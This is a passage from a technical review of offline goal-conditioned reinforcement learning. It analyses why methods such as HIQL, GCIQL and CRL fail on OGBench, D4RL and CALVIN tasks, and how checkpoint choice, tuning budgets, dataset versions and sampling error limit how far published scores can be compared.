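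A second test from the same study hints at when a policy can safely depart from the recorded actions. Cetin and colleagues left training unchanged, but at test time they drew 50 actions from the policy and performed the one with the highest estimated value. This should help if the policy follows its data too closely. With large networks, it raised AWAC's score on a four-legged body from 86.7 to 95.6 but lowered it on a humanoid from 88.3 to 78.6. On D4RL's AntMaze, it raised implicit Q-learning's average score from 65 to 77.

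Cetin and colleagues suggest that coverage explains the difference. The data for the four-legged body includes deliberate exploration, so the value function is trained on the results of many actions. The humanoid data contains only purposeful behaviour, so value estimates for other actions are guesses.

### Value differences lost in noise

A method that learns values can still choose badly if its estimates are slightly wrong. In *HIQL*, Park and colleagues worked out how badly for an agent on a line that moves one unit left or right at each step. The goal lies T units to the right, and the true value of a position is minus its distance from the goal. They assume that the learned value has an error proportional to that distance:

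V̂(s,g) = V\*(s,g) · (1 + σz),

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, drawn independently for each pair of position and goal, and σ sets the size of the errors.

A policy without subgoals compares the positions on either side. They lie T − 1 and T + 1 units from the goal, so the right-hand position is truly better by 2, wherever the goal is. The errors in the two estimates have a combined variance of

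σ²(T − 1)² + σ²(T + 1)² = σ²(2T² + 2).

The policy moves the wrong way when the error outweighs the true difference of 2. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability is

Φ(−2 / (σ√(2T² + 2))) = Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))).

With σ = 0.1, this gives an error rate of 8% when the goal is 10 units away, 39% at 50 units and 47% at 200 units, where the policy does little better than chance.

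Now suppose a high-level policy chooses between subgoals k units to the left and right. The true difference grows to 2k, while the variance is σ²(2T² + 2k²), so the probability of choosing the wrong subgoal is

Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))).

The low-level policy then moves towards a subgoal only k units away, and its error rate is the earlier formula with k in place of T. The two error rates added together give an upper limit on the chance of a wrong move. For T = 50 and σ = 0.1:

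| Subgoal distance k | High-level error | Low-level error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0% | 39% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 25 | 0% | 29% | 29% |

The best subgoal distance is near √T, or about 7, because the high-level and low-level problems are then equally hard. Subgoals that are too close make the high-level policy's problem harder, while subgoals that are too far make the low-level policy's problem harder.

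### Noise in the Procgen mazes

Park and colleagues checked the argument in the Procgen mazes, where the true distances are easy to compute. The learned values generally became noisier as the goal got farther away, as the formula assumes. Their comparison of each policy's moves with the oracle's also gives separate figures for goals at least 50 steps away:

| Method | Training mazes, all goals | Training mazes, distant goals | New mazes, all goals | New mazes, distant goals |
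|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 61.9% | 49.3% | 60.3% | 47.5% |
| GC-POR | 64.5% | 48.1% | 63.6% | 47.2% |
| HIQL | 66.6% | 56.8% | 68.0% | 59.9% |

When the goals are distant, HIQL's lead over GCIVL grows from 5 to 8 points in the training mazes and from 8 to 12 points in new mazes. The leads on distant goals are a little over two standard errors if each figure averages eight independent runs. GC-POR also has two levels, but its subgoals are always one step away. The formula predicts no benefit from such close subgoals, and GC-POR is no more accurate than GCIVL on distant goals.

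The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Park and colleagues note that this might not hold for a smooth neural network, which tends to make similar errors at neighbouring positions. Similar errors largely cancel when the policy compares the two positions. If the errors on either side had a correlation of 0.9, for example, the error rate at 50 units would be about 19% instead of 39%. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why distance makes the choice harder than for predicting error rates.

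Noisy values can also occur without diverse data, since diversity doesn't appear in the formula and the Procgen recordings are optimal walks. Diversity could still increase the noise, because a goal-conditioned value function must estimate a value for every pair of state and goal, and doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Long tasks add to the problem because they make T larger.

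### Faint signals in the explore data

Discounting makes distant goals harder still, as in the giant maze. For GCIVL in the large maze, Park and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99 and α, the constant in the weights of advantage-weighted regression, to 10. With these settings, an action that takes the ant one step closer to the goal and an action that takes it one step farther away compare as follows:

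| Distance to the goal | Weight of the better action relative to the worse |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | About 1,600 to 1 |
| 200 steps | About 15 to 1 |
| 400 steps | About 1.4 to 1 |

When the goal is 400 steps away, GCIVL comes close to simply copying the actions in the dataset, even if its values are perfect. HIQL's subgoals should fix this because, with the same α, a subgoal 25 steps closer to the goal gets thousands of times the weight of one 25 steps farther away.

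HIQL scores 37 to GCIVL's 19 in the medium explore maze, but only 4 to GCIVL's 10 in the large one. HIQL may trail there because GCIVL uses a higher expectile, 0.9 against 0.7. If the recorded actions in some state are equally likely to move the ant any distance from one step back to one step forward, the estimated progress per action is half a step with an expectile of 0.9 and about a fifth of a step with 0.7.

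Both methods would therefore overestimate the travel time, GCIVL by a factor of two and HIQL by nearly five. For a goal 200 steps away, GCIVL would estimate about 400 steps and HIQL about 960. With a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining signal is about 0.02 for GCIVL and less than 0.0001 for HIQL. The difference matters much less on purposeful recordings, because most of their actions already make progress. This explanation fits the scores, but Park and colleagues did not test it. Training HIQL on the explore data with an expectile of 0.9 would be a simple check.

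### Errors that build up during training

Learning the value function also adds noise, because each estimate relies on others that may still be wrong. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* measured this in a small artificial task whose correct values are known. As the task grew from 256 to 2,048 steps, the error rose rapidly for TD-n, which in this test looks 64 steps ahead and relies on its own estimates beyond that. The error stayed fairly flat for DCRL, which learns short distances before long ones.

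In the same paper's tests on its largest datasets, ordinary temporal-difference learning scored 3 on the humanoid's giant maze with a billion steps of data, while TD-n, which looks farther ahead, scored 78. The data was equally diverse for both methods, so the low score came from the way ordinary temporal-difference learning learned values. On the task with four cubes, however, the two methods scored 20 and 21, so looking farther ahead made almost no difference.

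### Networks that are too small

Data from mixed sources can also exceed a network's capacity. Cetin and colleagues built a test called MOOD with four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They trained controllers for different objectives, such as standing, walking and running, and kept a random tenth of the experience from each. For most bodies they also trained a controller rewarded for finding unfamiliar states. They compared training on data collected for the target task with training on all the data pooled, with rewards recalculated for that task.

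Scores fell on the pooled dataset even though it contained all the data that had worked on its own. In the most striking case, AWAC learned to make the humanoid stand from any one of three sets of recordings, which showed a controller learning to stand, walk or run, but it failed almost completely when trained on all three together.

Cetin and colleagues considered several explanations. They tested for excessive caution by drawing extra actions, as described above. They trained five value networks instead of two in case the value estimates were too uncertain, and changed how training examples were sampled in case the advantage weights were too erratic. Finally, they enlarged the policy network from two layers of 256 units to five layers of 1,024, and the value networks from two layers of 256 units to three. The larger policy network has 64 times as many connections between its hidden layers.

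Only the larger networks closed the gap. In the table, 100 is the highest return of any recording in the dataset, and the large networks use five value networks:

| Method | Humanoid: target data, small | Humanoid: mixed data, small | Humanoid: mixed data, large | All bodies: target data, small | All bodies: mixed data, small | All bodies: mixed data, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 74.8 | 26.1 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 71.2 | 93.4 |
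| AWAC | 70.6 | 18.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 69.1 | 91.8 |
| TD3+BC | 47.1 | 11.7 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 69.1 | 93.3 |

The extra value networks contributed little, as the large version of implicit Q-learning still averaged 93.3 with only two. Cetin and colleagues suggest that a small network uses its capacity to learn about situations that don't matter for the task, such as running when the aim is to stand.

The table compares large networks on mixed data with small networks on target data, so it doesn't show that diversity is harmless to a large network. On the humanoid, large networks did better with mixed data than small ones did with target data, which suggests that small network size was limiting scores even before the data was pooled.

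TD3, which has no copying term, improved with the pooled data. With small networks, its average score over the four bodies rose from 46 to 60. This fits the idea that a value function makes fewer bad estimates when it is trained on more kinds of action. TD3 still scored below 5 on the humanoid with either dataset, so removing the copying term isn't a general solution.

Large networks also improved scores greatly in D4RL's AntMaze tasks, but only marginally in its running and hopping tasks. Cetin and colleagues point out that the running data comes from controllers trained for the task itself, while the AntMaze data comes from walks to many destinations.

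All these tests use rewards for a single task, and the policy never receives a goal. A goal-conditioned policy has to represent a different behaviour for each goal, so a small network might limit it even more, but these experiments don't show this. OGBench's reference methods use three layers of 512 units. They have eight times as many connections between hidden layers as Cetin and colleagues' small policy, and an eighth as many as the large policy. Rerunning the explore datasets with larger networks would show whether network size explains any of the zero scores.

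### The goals used in training

A policy can also fail because it trains on the wrong goals. GCBC uses later states as goals, and in the explore data nearly all of these are close to where the ant already was, so GCBC trains on hardly any examples of heading for the far side of the maze.

For the other methods, Park and colleagues choose goals separately for the value function and the policy. QRL learns its distances from random goals alone, and CRL contrasts later states with random ones. When GCIVL, GCIQL and HIQL train their value functions, 20% of the goals are the current state, 50% come from later in the same recording and 30% are random states from the whole dataset. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later states are on average about 100 steps ahead, and fewer than 2% are more than 400 steps ahead. In the explore data, an ant that has wandered for 100 steps is typically only about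 30 steps' walk from where it started. These three methods must therefore learn nearly everything about the value of distant goals from the random 30%.

When the policy trains on explore data, all its goals are random. These goals cover the routes in the test, but most are far away, where differences in value are hardest to detect. Goals from the same trajectory would give clearer signals, but only for routes too short to be useful.

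The faint signal from distant goals may also help explain why goals from the same recording usually work better for the policy in OGBench. Park and colleagues list the reason for this as an open question.

*Recursive Value Learning* shows that the choice of goals for the value function matters too. DCRL averaged 68 over ten OGBench environments, but only 45 without the part of its training that uses goals from the whole dataset. According to the paper, this is because at least half of the recorded segments in the other part are single steps, and a network trained only on such segments generalises poorly to distant goals.

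Changing the balance between near and distant goals may not be enough, though. The paper also tested TRL, an earlier method that estimates a long distance by adding two shorter ones, with more training weight on nearby goals. TRL's score in the humanoid's giant maze stayed between 52 and 54 regardless of the weighting.

### Data that is too clean

Methods fail just as badly when the data has too little noise. When Park and colleagues varied the noise in a scripted expert's actions, the success rate for moving a single cube was 99% with a suitable amount of noise and 6% with none. The experiment probably used GCIQL, since 99% is also that method's score on the standard noisy dataset.

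Recordings made without noise don't show what a different action would have done or how to return to the usual path after drifting off it.

OGBench's noisy datasets mix clean and noisy behaviour. The script picks a noise level at the start of each recording, and it looks at the current state before each action, so it can correct its own mistakes. In the play datasets, the script follows a fixed plan with smaller, gradually drifting noise. Each cell below gives the score on play data and then on noisy data:

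| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 6, 8 | 53, 71 | 68, 99 | 5, 25 | 19, 38 | 15, 41 |
| Two cubes | 1, 1 | 36, 14 | 40, 23 | 1, 3 | 10, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Scene | 5, 1 | 42, 26 | 51, 26 | 5, 9 | 19, 1 | 38, 25 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3 | 2, 1 | 6, 42 | 95, 94 | 1, 0 | 3, 30 | 12, 51 |

On the single cube, every method that learns values improved by at least 18 points, while GCBC hardly changed. This fits the idea that noise helps by adding the results of alternative actions to the data, since GCBC doesn't compare actions.

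With two cubes and in the scene environment, most scores fell instead. Noise may spoil many of the recorded manipulations, leaving fewer complete ones in the same number of steps. But when HIQL learned from images, its score with two cubes rose from 39 on play data to 59 on noisy data. The noisy recordings therefore contain enough information for better results, so part of the drop in scores must come from how the methods use it.

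The noisy and explore datasets both have high coverage, yet GCIQL scores 99 on one cube with noisy data and 0 in the large maze with explore data. The noisy recordings include many complete, purposeful movements with random variations around them, while the explore recordings contain only the variations.

### More data of the same kind

Larger datasets help some methods and not others. In *Recursive Value Learning*, a copying method called FBC scored between 0 and 1 on five hard OGBench tasks with datasets of 100 million to a billion steps. Averaging different actions together is unlikely to explain these scores, because FBC uses a flow model, which can represent several distinct actions in one state. But FBC has no value function to identify which recorded actions lead to a distant goal. GCBC does far worse on the explore data than on the navigate data, even though the explore data has five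 times as many steps.

### Matching causes to failures

Some failures have a well-supported cause, while others still have several candidates:

| Failure | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC on explore data | Averaging of random actions, and no distant goals in training | Strong |
| CRL on explore data | Too little improvement over aimless behaviour | Fairly strong |
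| GCIQL and QRL on explore data | Trouble turning values into actions | Weak |
| Low accuracy on distant goals in Procgen | Noise in the value function | Fairly strong |
| Small networks on mixed sources | Too little capacity, especially in the policy | Strong for rewards, untested for goals |
| One cube without action noise | No alternative actions to compare | Strong |
| CALVIN | Conflicting actions and difficulty choosing the next subtask | Moderate |

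Unlike the explore data, CALVIN's recordings show people completing real subtasks, so wandering is a poor explanation for the low scores there. The closest comparison is MOOD, where useful behaviour is mixed with a large amount of irrelevant behaviour, but nobody has reported whether larger networks fix the low scores in CALVIN.

In OGBench, a researcher could separate two of the remaining causes, short journeys and noisy actions, by editing the script that makes the explore data. The ant currently changes direction every 10 steps and moves with heavy noise. Changing direction every 100 steps would raise the typical distance covered in a recording from about 70 steps' walk to about 220 without changing the noise. If scores then rose sharply, the short journeys would be mainly responsible, but if scores stayed near 0, the noise would be the more likely cause.

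## How far published scores can be compared

A paper that introduces an offline method usually compares its score with those of older methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers typically copy the older scores from earlier papers. This comparison is fair only if researchers tuned, tested and reported all the methods in the same way on the same data, which they often did not.

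### Retuned baselines

Park and colleagues compared their OGBench reference versions of six methods with the scores that earlier papers had reported for D4RL's large AntMaze datasets:

| Method | Diverse, earlier paper | Diverse, OGBench version | Change | Play, earlier paper | Play, OGBench version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 20 | 41 | +21 | 23 | 39 | +16 |
| GCIVL | 51 | 64 | +13 | 57 | 58 | +1 |
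| GCIQL | 30 | 64 | +34 | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| QRL | 52 | 37 | −15 | 53 | 38 | −15 |
| CRL | 54 | 79 | +25 | 49 | 74 | +25 |
| HIQL | 88 | 87 | −1 | 86 | 87 | +1 |

On the diverse data, HIQL's lead over CRL shrinks from 34 points to 8 when CRL has a better implementation. The remaining lead is more than three standard errors, so HIQL is probably still the better method there.

HIQL's score hardly changed, probably because its developers had already tuned it for these datasets. Seohong Park is the first author of both *HIQL* and *OGBench*, so the retuning reduced the lead of his own method. Park and colleagues attribute the other methods' gains to extensive testing of design choices and settings, but they don't report how much each change contributed.

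Published margins are often smaller than these changes. *HIQL* reports a 6-point lead over TAP, its closest rival on the large diverse data. The top four scores on Wizwand's list for Kitchen's partial dataset are within 2.5 points of each other. A new method that scored 50 would be 20 points above the older GCIQL result but 14 points below the retuned one.

Copying another paper's settings doesn't guarantee a fair baseline. When Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reimplemented CQL for *CORL*, the published settings performed worse than claimed on most tasks, and they had to tune the method heavily. On AntMaze, CQL's value networks needed five hidden layers, a depth that hurt performance on other tasks. Settings from reference code written in JAX also sometimes did much worse in their PyTorch implementations.

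### The choice of checkpoint

A policy's success rate rises and falls during training, so its reported score depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, the researchers use. *OGBench* averages the last three tests of each run, after 800,000, 900,000 and a million training updates. The earlier paper's score of 52 for QRL was the highest from any test. QRL scored 37 in *OGBench*, but that paper also used a new implementation, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of checkpoint choice alone.

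Chance could produce much of such a gap. Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time throughout training, and a researcher tests it ten times on 50 episodes each. The highest of the ten results will be about 51% on average.

Averaging over eight training runs doesn't remove this bias if the researcher picks the best checkpoint separately for each run, because every run's score is then too high. If the researcher uses the eight runs' average score to pick one point in training for all of them, the expected bias falls to about 4 points. Real changes in performance during training widen the gap further, since the best checkpoint may catch a brief peak.

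Tarasov and colleagues report both the last and best scores to show a method's potential and any overfitting. Scores from the best checkpoint, such as those in *Minari*, shouldn't be ranked alongside scores from the end of training.

### Tuning in the test simulator

Every method has settings to choose, such as how closely the policy should follow the recorded actions. The easiest way is to train a policy with each setting, run them all in the simulator and keep the best. But an offline method is supposed to work without trying policies out, and a hospital or factory may not be able to test dozens of them.

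Fu and colleagues hoped to prevent this in D4RL by providing separate tasks for tuning. For AntMaze, they listed an evaluation version of each of the six tasks, and researchers should report scores on these versions without further tuning.

Later work has mostly not followed this protocol. The AntMaze scores in *OGBench* and *CORL* are for the tasks that Fu and colleagues set aside for tuning. Fu and colleagues' results table also lists these tasks, although they used default settings wherever possible. Jackson and colleagues report that many papers tune extensively with online tests before reporting final scores. Some papers tune only on related datasets, but others tune on the target task, and some change the range of settings from one task to the next. Jackson and colleagues argue that this amounts to proposing a different method for each task.

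OGBench only partly solves this problem. Park and colleagues tuned all six methods by a similar amount. Apart from the discount factor, they kept each method's value-learning settings the same across the benchmark, but they tuned the settings for turning values into actions separately for each category of dataset. The six scores are therefore fairly comparable with each other, but not with the score of a later method that receives more tuning. OGBench also supplies validation recordings for every dataset, so researchers can check a policy's predictions without running it, but this check doesn't measure the policy's success rate.

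### How many policies a researcher may try

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) proposes reporting scores for different online budgets, meaning the number of policies a researcher may try in the simulator. Suppose a method has three possible settings, which score 20, 40 and 60. The expected score is 40 for one setting chosen at random, about 53 for the best of two, and 60 for the best of all three, so a larger budget can raise the reported score by 20 points with no change to the method.

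They applied this to published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forwards:

| Policies tried | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | No more settings | 2,161 |
| 8 | No more settings | 2,391 |
| 30 | No more settings | 2,832 |

CQL's best score was 2,832 and behavioural cloning's was 2,179, but CQL had 30 tries and cloning had three. Someone who could try only four policies would do slightly better with cloning, which a paper reporting only the best scores would not show. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that the preferred method also depended on the number of policies tried in other robot tasks, and that cloning was often competitive in finance and energy management when few were tried. None of these tasks involves reaching a goal.

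Jackson and colleagues extended the idea to D4RL's large diverse AntMaze data, Kitchen's mixed data and seven other datasets. For each method, they fixed a range of settings, trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from it, and recorded many test episodes for each policy. They then simulated a researcher who has eight of these policies and a limited number of test episodes. The researcher runs one episode at a time, favouring policies that have done well so far or have had few tests. After each episode, the method's score is the true average of the policy that currently looks best. They repeated this simulation 500 times.

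No method did well on every dataset. Implicit Q-learning came first at some budget on four of the nine datasets, and ReBRAC, which maximises learned values while penalising departures from the recorded actions, did so on five. Outside the running and hopping tasks, three methods that learn a model of the simulator never ranked above sixth of ten and never beat behavioural cloning. In their original papers, these three methods were tested only on movement tasks like running and hopping.

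Testing more policies sometimes led to a worse choice. In Hopper, some ReBRAC policies scored lower than others on average but higher in their best episode, so a researcher who had seen only one episode of each could easily prefer them. AntMaze has a related problem because each episode either succeeds or fails, so a policy that succeeds half the time can look perfect after one episode.

### Sampling error and differences between runs

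Even if two groups tune their methods in the same way, chance affects the scores. For a true success rate p and n independent episodes, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a success rate of 60% measured over 50 episodes, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. Averaging over eight independent training runs divides it by √8, giving about 2.5 points. When two methods each have eight such runs, the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.5 points, so a gap of less than 7 points is within two standard errors.

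This calculation assumes that every training run produces an equally good policy, but the runs usually differ. Park and colleagues' QRL score of 37 on the large diverse data has a standard deviation of 14 across runs. Their usual procedure gives 150 test episodes per run for a single goal, and chance in those episodes would explain a standard deviation of only about 4. Most of the spread therefore comes from differences between the trained policies, so more training runs would make the average score more precise, but more test episodes would hardly help.

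Having fewer runs can make the problem worse. In Tarasov and colleagues' results, ReBRAC scores 52 on the large play data and implicit Q-learning scores 42. ReBRAC's standard deviation is 29 over four runs, so the 10-point lead has a standard error of about 15. On the large diverse data, ReBRAC leads by 64 to 30 with a standard deviation of only 5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the lead. In CALVIN, where HIQL's standard deviation was close to 40, even eight runs leave a standard error of 14 points.

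Repeated runs also use the same recordings, settings, evaluation goals and rule for choosing a checkpoint, so adding more runs can't reveal or remove a bias from any of these. In OGBench, a researcher could measure the effect of the particular recordings by generating several datasets with the same script and different random seeds, but the published scores use one fixed dataset for each task.

### Dataset versions

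Two papers can use the same dataset name for different data. Fu and colleagues introduced D4RL's AntMaze datasets as v0, while *CORL* and *OGBench* give scores for v2. The D4RL paper doesn't describe v2. These are the scores for two methods that appear in both D4RL and *CORL*:

| Dataset | Cloning, v0 | Cloning, v2 | CQL, v0 | CQL, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze, fixed goal | 65.0 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 92.8 |
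| Umaze, diverse | 55.0 | 47.3 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 65.8 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 0.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 20.5 |

From v0 to v2, CQL gains 19 points on one umaze dataset and loses 47 on the other, so no simple correction converts v0 scores into v2 scores. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though, because Fu and colleagues trained for 500,000 updates and averaged three runs, while Tarasov and colleagues trained for a million updates, averaged four runs and retuned CQL. The v0 and v2 scores belong in separate tables until someone trains one method on both versions with the same code and settings, which would show what the new version changed.

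The Minari datasets use a different route planner from D4RL's. They also use a newly trained walking controller and newer simulator environments, labelled v4, according to *Ant Maze*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the rebuilt data. The medium and large diverse datasets come from different environments than the play datasets, which may help explain why the algorithms tested in *Minari* did so much worse on diverse data.

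A success rate on the rebuilt data therefore can't be used in place of one on D4RL, and the Farama Foundation doesn't provide scores that would connect the two. Version numbers don't help, because each project numbers its datasets separately. Minari's v1 datasets are newer than D4RL's v2, and OGBench's AntMaze datasets are labelled v0. If a paper gives only the name "antmaze-large", it could refer to any of the three.

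### What a score of 100 means

Normalised scores can also mislead when a paper averages them across tasks. D4RL calculates them as

100 × (score − random score)/(reference score − random score),

but the reference varies. In AntMaze and Kitchen it is an estimate of the highest possible score, so 100 means complete success. In Maze2D it is the score of the controller that collected the data, which a good policy can exceed. SAC-N, a method that relies on the lowest estimate from many value networks, averages 141 in Maze2D and 0 in AntMaze in Tarasov and colleagues' results. Its average of 44 over all their tasks therefore reveals almost nothing about whether it can reach a goal.

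### What a paper should state

Readers can compare a new score with an older one only if both papers give the following details:

- The benchmark, dataset and simulator versions, and the number of recorded steps.
- The starting states and goals in the test, the form in which the policy receives the goal, and the rule for success.
- Which baseline scores the researchers copied and which they produced themselves.
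- The range of settings for each method, how many they tried, and which tasks and how many simulator episodes they used to choose among them.
- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, fixed before the final test.
- The number of training runs, the number of episodes per run, and the score of every run.

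## Which kind of generalisation each benchmark tests

Even two scores that researchers measured in exactly the same way can describe different abilities, because the benchmarks differ in what changes between training and testing. A test may set a journey that no recording contains, ask for a new combination of subtasks, require a longer route, or move the robot to a new maze or desk. The table separates the two tests called CALVIN, and OGBench's mazes from its robot-arm tasks:

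| Benchmark | How the data were made | How the policy receives the goal | Goals scored | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (D4RL) | A controller walks the ant between hand-picked places ("play") or random places ("diverse") | Target x and y, plus the body pose from the first recorded state | 1 | Very little, since the recordings already contain most of the start-goal pairs |
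| Franka Kitchen | People steer the arm and move four objects in each recording | Target object positions, plus the arm's first recorded pose | 1 per dataset | The combination of four subtasks in mixed; nothing in complete or partial |
| CALVIN, instructions | People steer the arm freely, with no task ("play") | A written instruction | 1,000 chains of five | The wording and, in one of three settings, the whole desk |
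| CALVIN, goal-reaching | The same free steering, at one desk ("play") | Target object values, plus the arm's first recorded pose | 1 | Probably the full sequence of four subtasks |
| Procgen mazes | An oracle walks the best route to one goal after another | An image | 50 per evaluation | The maze's layout and appearance |
| OGBench, mazes | A controller walks to random goals, makes short trips or wanders | A complete state or an image | 5 per task | Long routes, in the stitch and explore datasets |
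| OGBench, robot arm | A script handles objects in random order ("play") | A complete state or an image | 5 per task | Combinations of cubes, household objects or lights |

None of these tests changes the dynamics. The robot keeps the same weight and motors, and OGBench's teleporters are random in the same way in the recordings and the test. A high score is therefore no evidence that a policy could cope with a worn joint or a heavier cube. Only the Procgen mazes and CALVIN's unseen desk change the appearance of the scene.

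Whether a new start-goal pair requires generalisation depends on the method. Fu and colleagues contrast stitching with generalising outside the dataset, a distinction that holds for temporal-difference learning. A method that copies recorded actions can't combine values from different recordings, so Ghugare and colleagues treat the new pair as a generalisation problem.

### Three meanings of "play"

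In all three kinds of play data, the recorded state leaves out what the robot was about to do. The data does not include the ant's waypoints, the people's intentions or the script's plan.

The play datasets in AntMaze, CALVIN and OGBench otherwise have little in common. Every AntMaze recording shows a journey towards a destination, even if that destination is irrelevant to the test. In CALVIN, people did whatever interested them, so some behaviours are rare. OGBench's script chooses the next object at random, so behaviours are more evenly common but follow no purposeful order. HGCBC, the two-level copying method, scored 65 on the play data from AntMaze's large maze and 3 on CALVIN's play data. The tasks also differ, so the data can't explain the whole gap, but success on one benchmark's play data doesn't guarantee success on another's.

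### Goals outside the training range

None of the five benchmarks directly tests goals outside the area that the recordings cover. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, built a set of simulated tasks for this purpose, in which a robot arm or hand must reach a position or push, slide or pick up an object. In one pushing dataset, the object and its targets are always on the right-hand side of the table. The test also includes cases where the object, the target or both start on the left.

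Nine of their 26 tasks stay within the training range and 17 go beyond it. Yang and colleagues tested each policy on 200 random goals per task and averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Success within the range | Success beyond it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 91.2 | 70.9 | 20.3 |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 | 26.0 |
| GoFAR | 83.3 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| CQL with relabelling | 68.7 | 46.5 | 22.2 |
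| GCSL | 62.3 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| DDPG with relabelling | 44.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |

GCSL copies actions on relabelled goals, much as GCBC does. GOAT (Yang and colleagues' own method), WGCSL and GoFAR also copy actions, but give more weight to those that a value function rates highly. DDPG maximises its learned values.

A method's scores on goals within the training range are a poor guide to its scores on goals outside it. GoFAR scores 15 points higher than CQL within the range but 6 points lower outside it. As with the gaps in Procgen, a small drop can simply mean that a method scores low on both kinds of goal, as DDPG does.

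Yang and colleagues suggest that CQL generalises less well than weighted copying because it is pessimistic about actions missing from the data. The results on reaching, pushing and picking up modestly support this explanation, with CQL falling from 92 to 64 and WGCSL from 97 to 74. Averaged over all tasks, CQL drops by less than WGCSL, but it does badly at sliding objects and controlling the hand even with familiar goals, so its scores on those tasks have little room to fall.

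Each drop may be partly because many of the new goals are farther away or higher up. The left and right sides should be about equally hard for the arm, so they give a cleaner comparison. Moving both the object and the target to the unfamiliar left side hurts WGCSL much more at pushing than at picking up. Its success falls from 93 to 48 at pushing, but only from 94 to 87 at picking up.

A simpler experiment shows how a policy can generalise to goals it has never seen. A point moves across an empty plane, and most of the recordings lie in the upper half of a circle. The test goals lie all round that circle and another of twice the radius. The best action is always to move straight towards the goal, up to a maximum step, so a policy that learns this rule can reach any goal. Behavioural cloning learned it from clean expert recordings but fitted the noise when the recordings were poor. WGCSL did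 well with both.

Value estimates improved behavioural cloning more than any other single addition on the robot tasks. Relabelling raised success on new goals from plain cloning's 22% to 29%, and weighting the actions by their estimated advantage raised it to 53%. All these tasks take place in open space, though. In a maze, moving straight towards the goal often means walking into a wall, so a method that applies a simple rule to new goals on a table may do no better than others in AntMaze or Procgen.

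### New states on the way to a goal

A policy pursuing a familiar goal can still drift from the recorded trajectories into unfamiliar states, so AntMaze and Kitchen test some generalisation even where the table lists little or nothing new.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how much this matters. They compared the policy's action π(s) with the action π\*(s) of a nearly optimal expert:

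error = E[(π(s) − π\*(s))²].

They averaged this error over the states in the training recordings, the states in separate validation recordings, and the states the policy visited during testing. They trained the policies offline with implicit Q-learning on six D4RL tasks, including Kitchen and medium and large AntMaze, then trained them further in the simulator.

In many of the tasks, as the policy improved with practice, its error fell on the states it visited but stayed flat on recorded states. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of performance.

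Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already be very good at choosing actions in recorded states, and that performance often depends on what the policy does in new ones. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because an error that stays flat isn't necessarily small. A policy can also differ from the expert without being worse, if several actions are equally good. Each policy learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder the problem becomes when the goal also changes.

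Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions in a goal-reaching version of the large ant maze and in a task where a robot hand twirls a pen. Performance generally improved as the recordings covered more states, even though the recorded actions got worse. This result agrees with the later noise experiment in *OGBench*, which shares three of its four authors with this study.

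They also found a remedy that needs no new data. At test time, it adjusts each action slightly in the direction that raises its estimated value,

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s,a),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. The Q function stays fixed, yet this one line of code improved on plain implicit Q-learning in many of the eight tasks they tried. In those tasks, the value function must have contained useful information about the new states that the policy had failed to learn.

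Park and colleagues recommend extracting a policy with DDPG+BC rather than advantage-weighted regression, having found it at least about as good in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, who favour weighted copying, which is what advantage-weighted regression does. But Yang and colleagues' main comparison includes DDPG only without a copying term, so it doesn't test DDPG+BC.

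Advantage-weighted regression stays within the range of recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can go somewhat beyond it. When the goal is unfamiliar, going beyond that range helps if the value function is accurate for that goal and hurts if it isn't.

### From short routes to long ones

Short recordings are easier to collect than long ones, so it would be useful if a policy could learn from short journeys and then make long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is possible. The policy needs a property they call planning invariance, which means that it picks the same action whether its goal is the final destination g or a waypoint w on the shortest route there:

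π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w).

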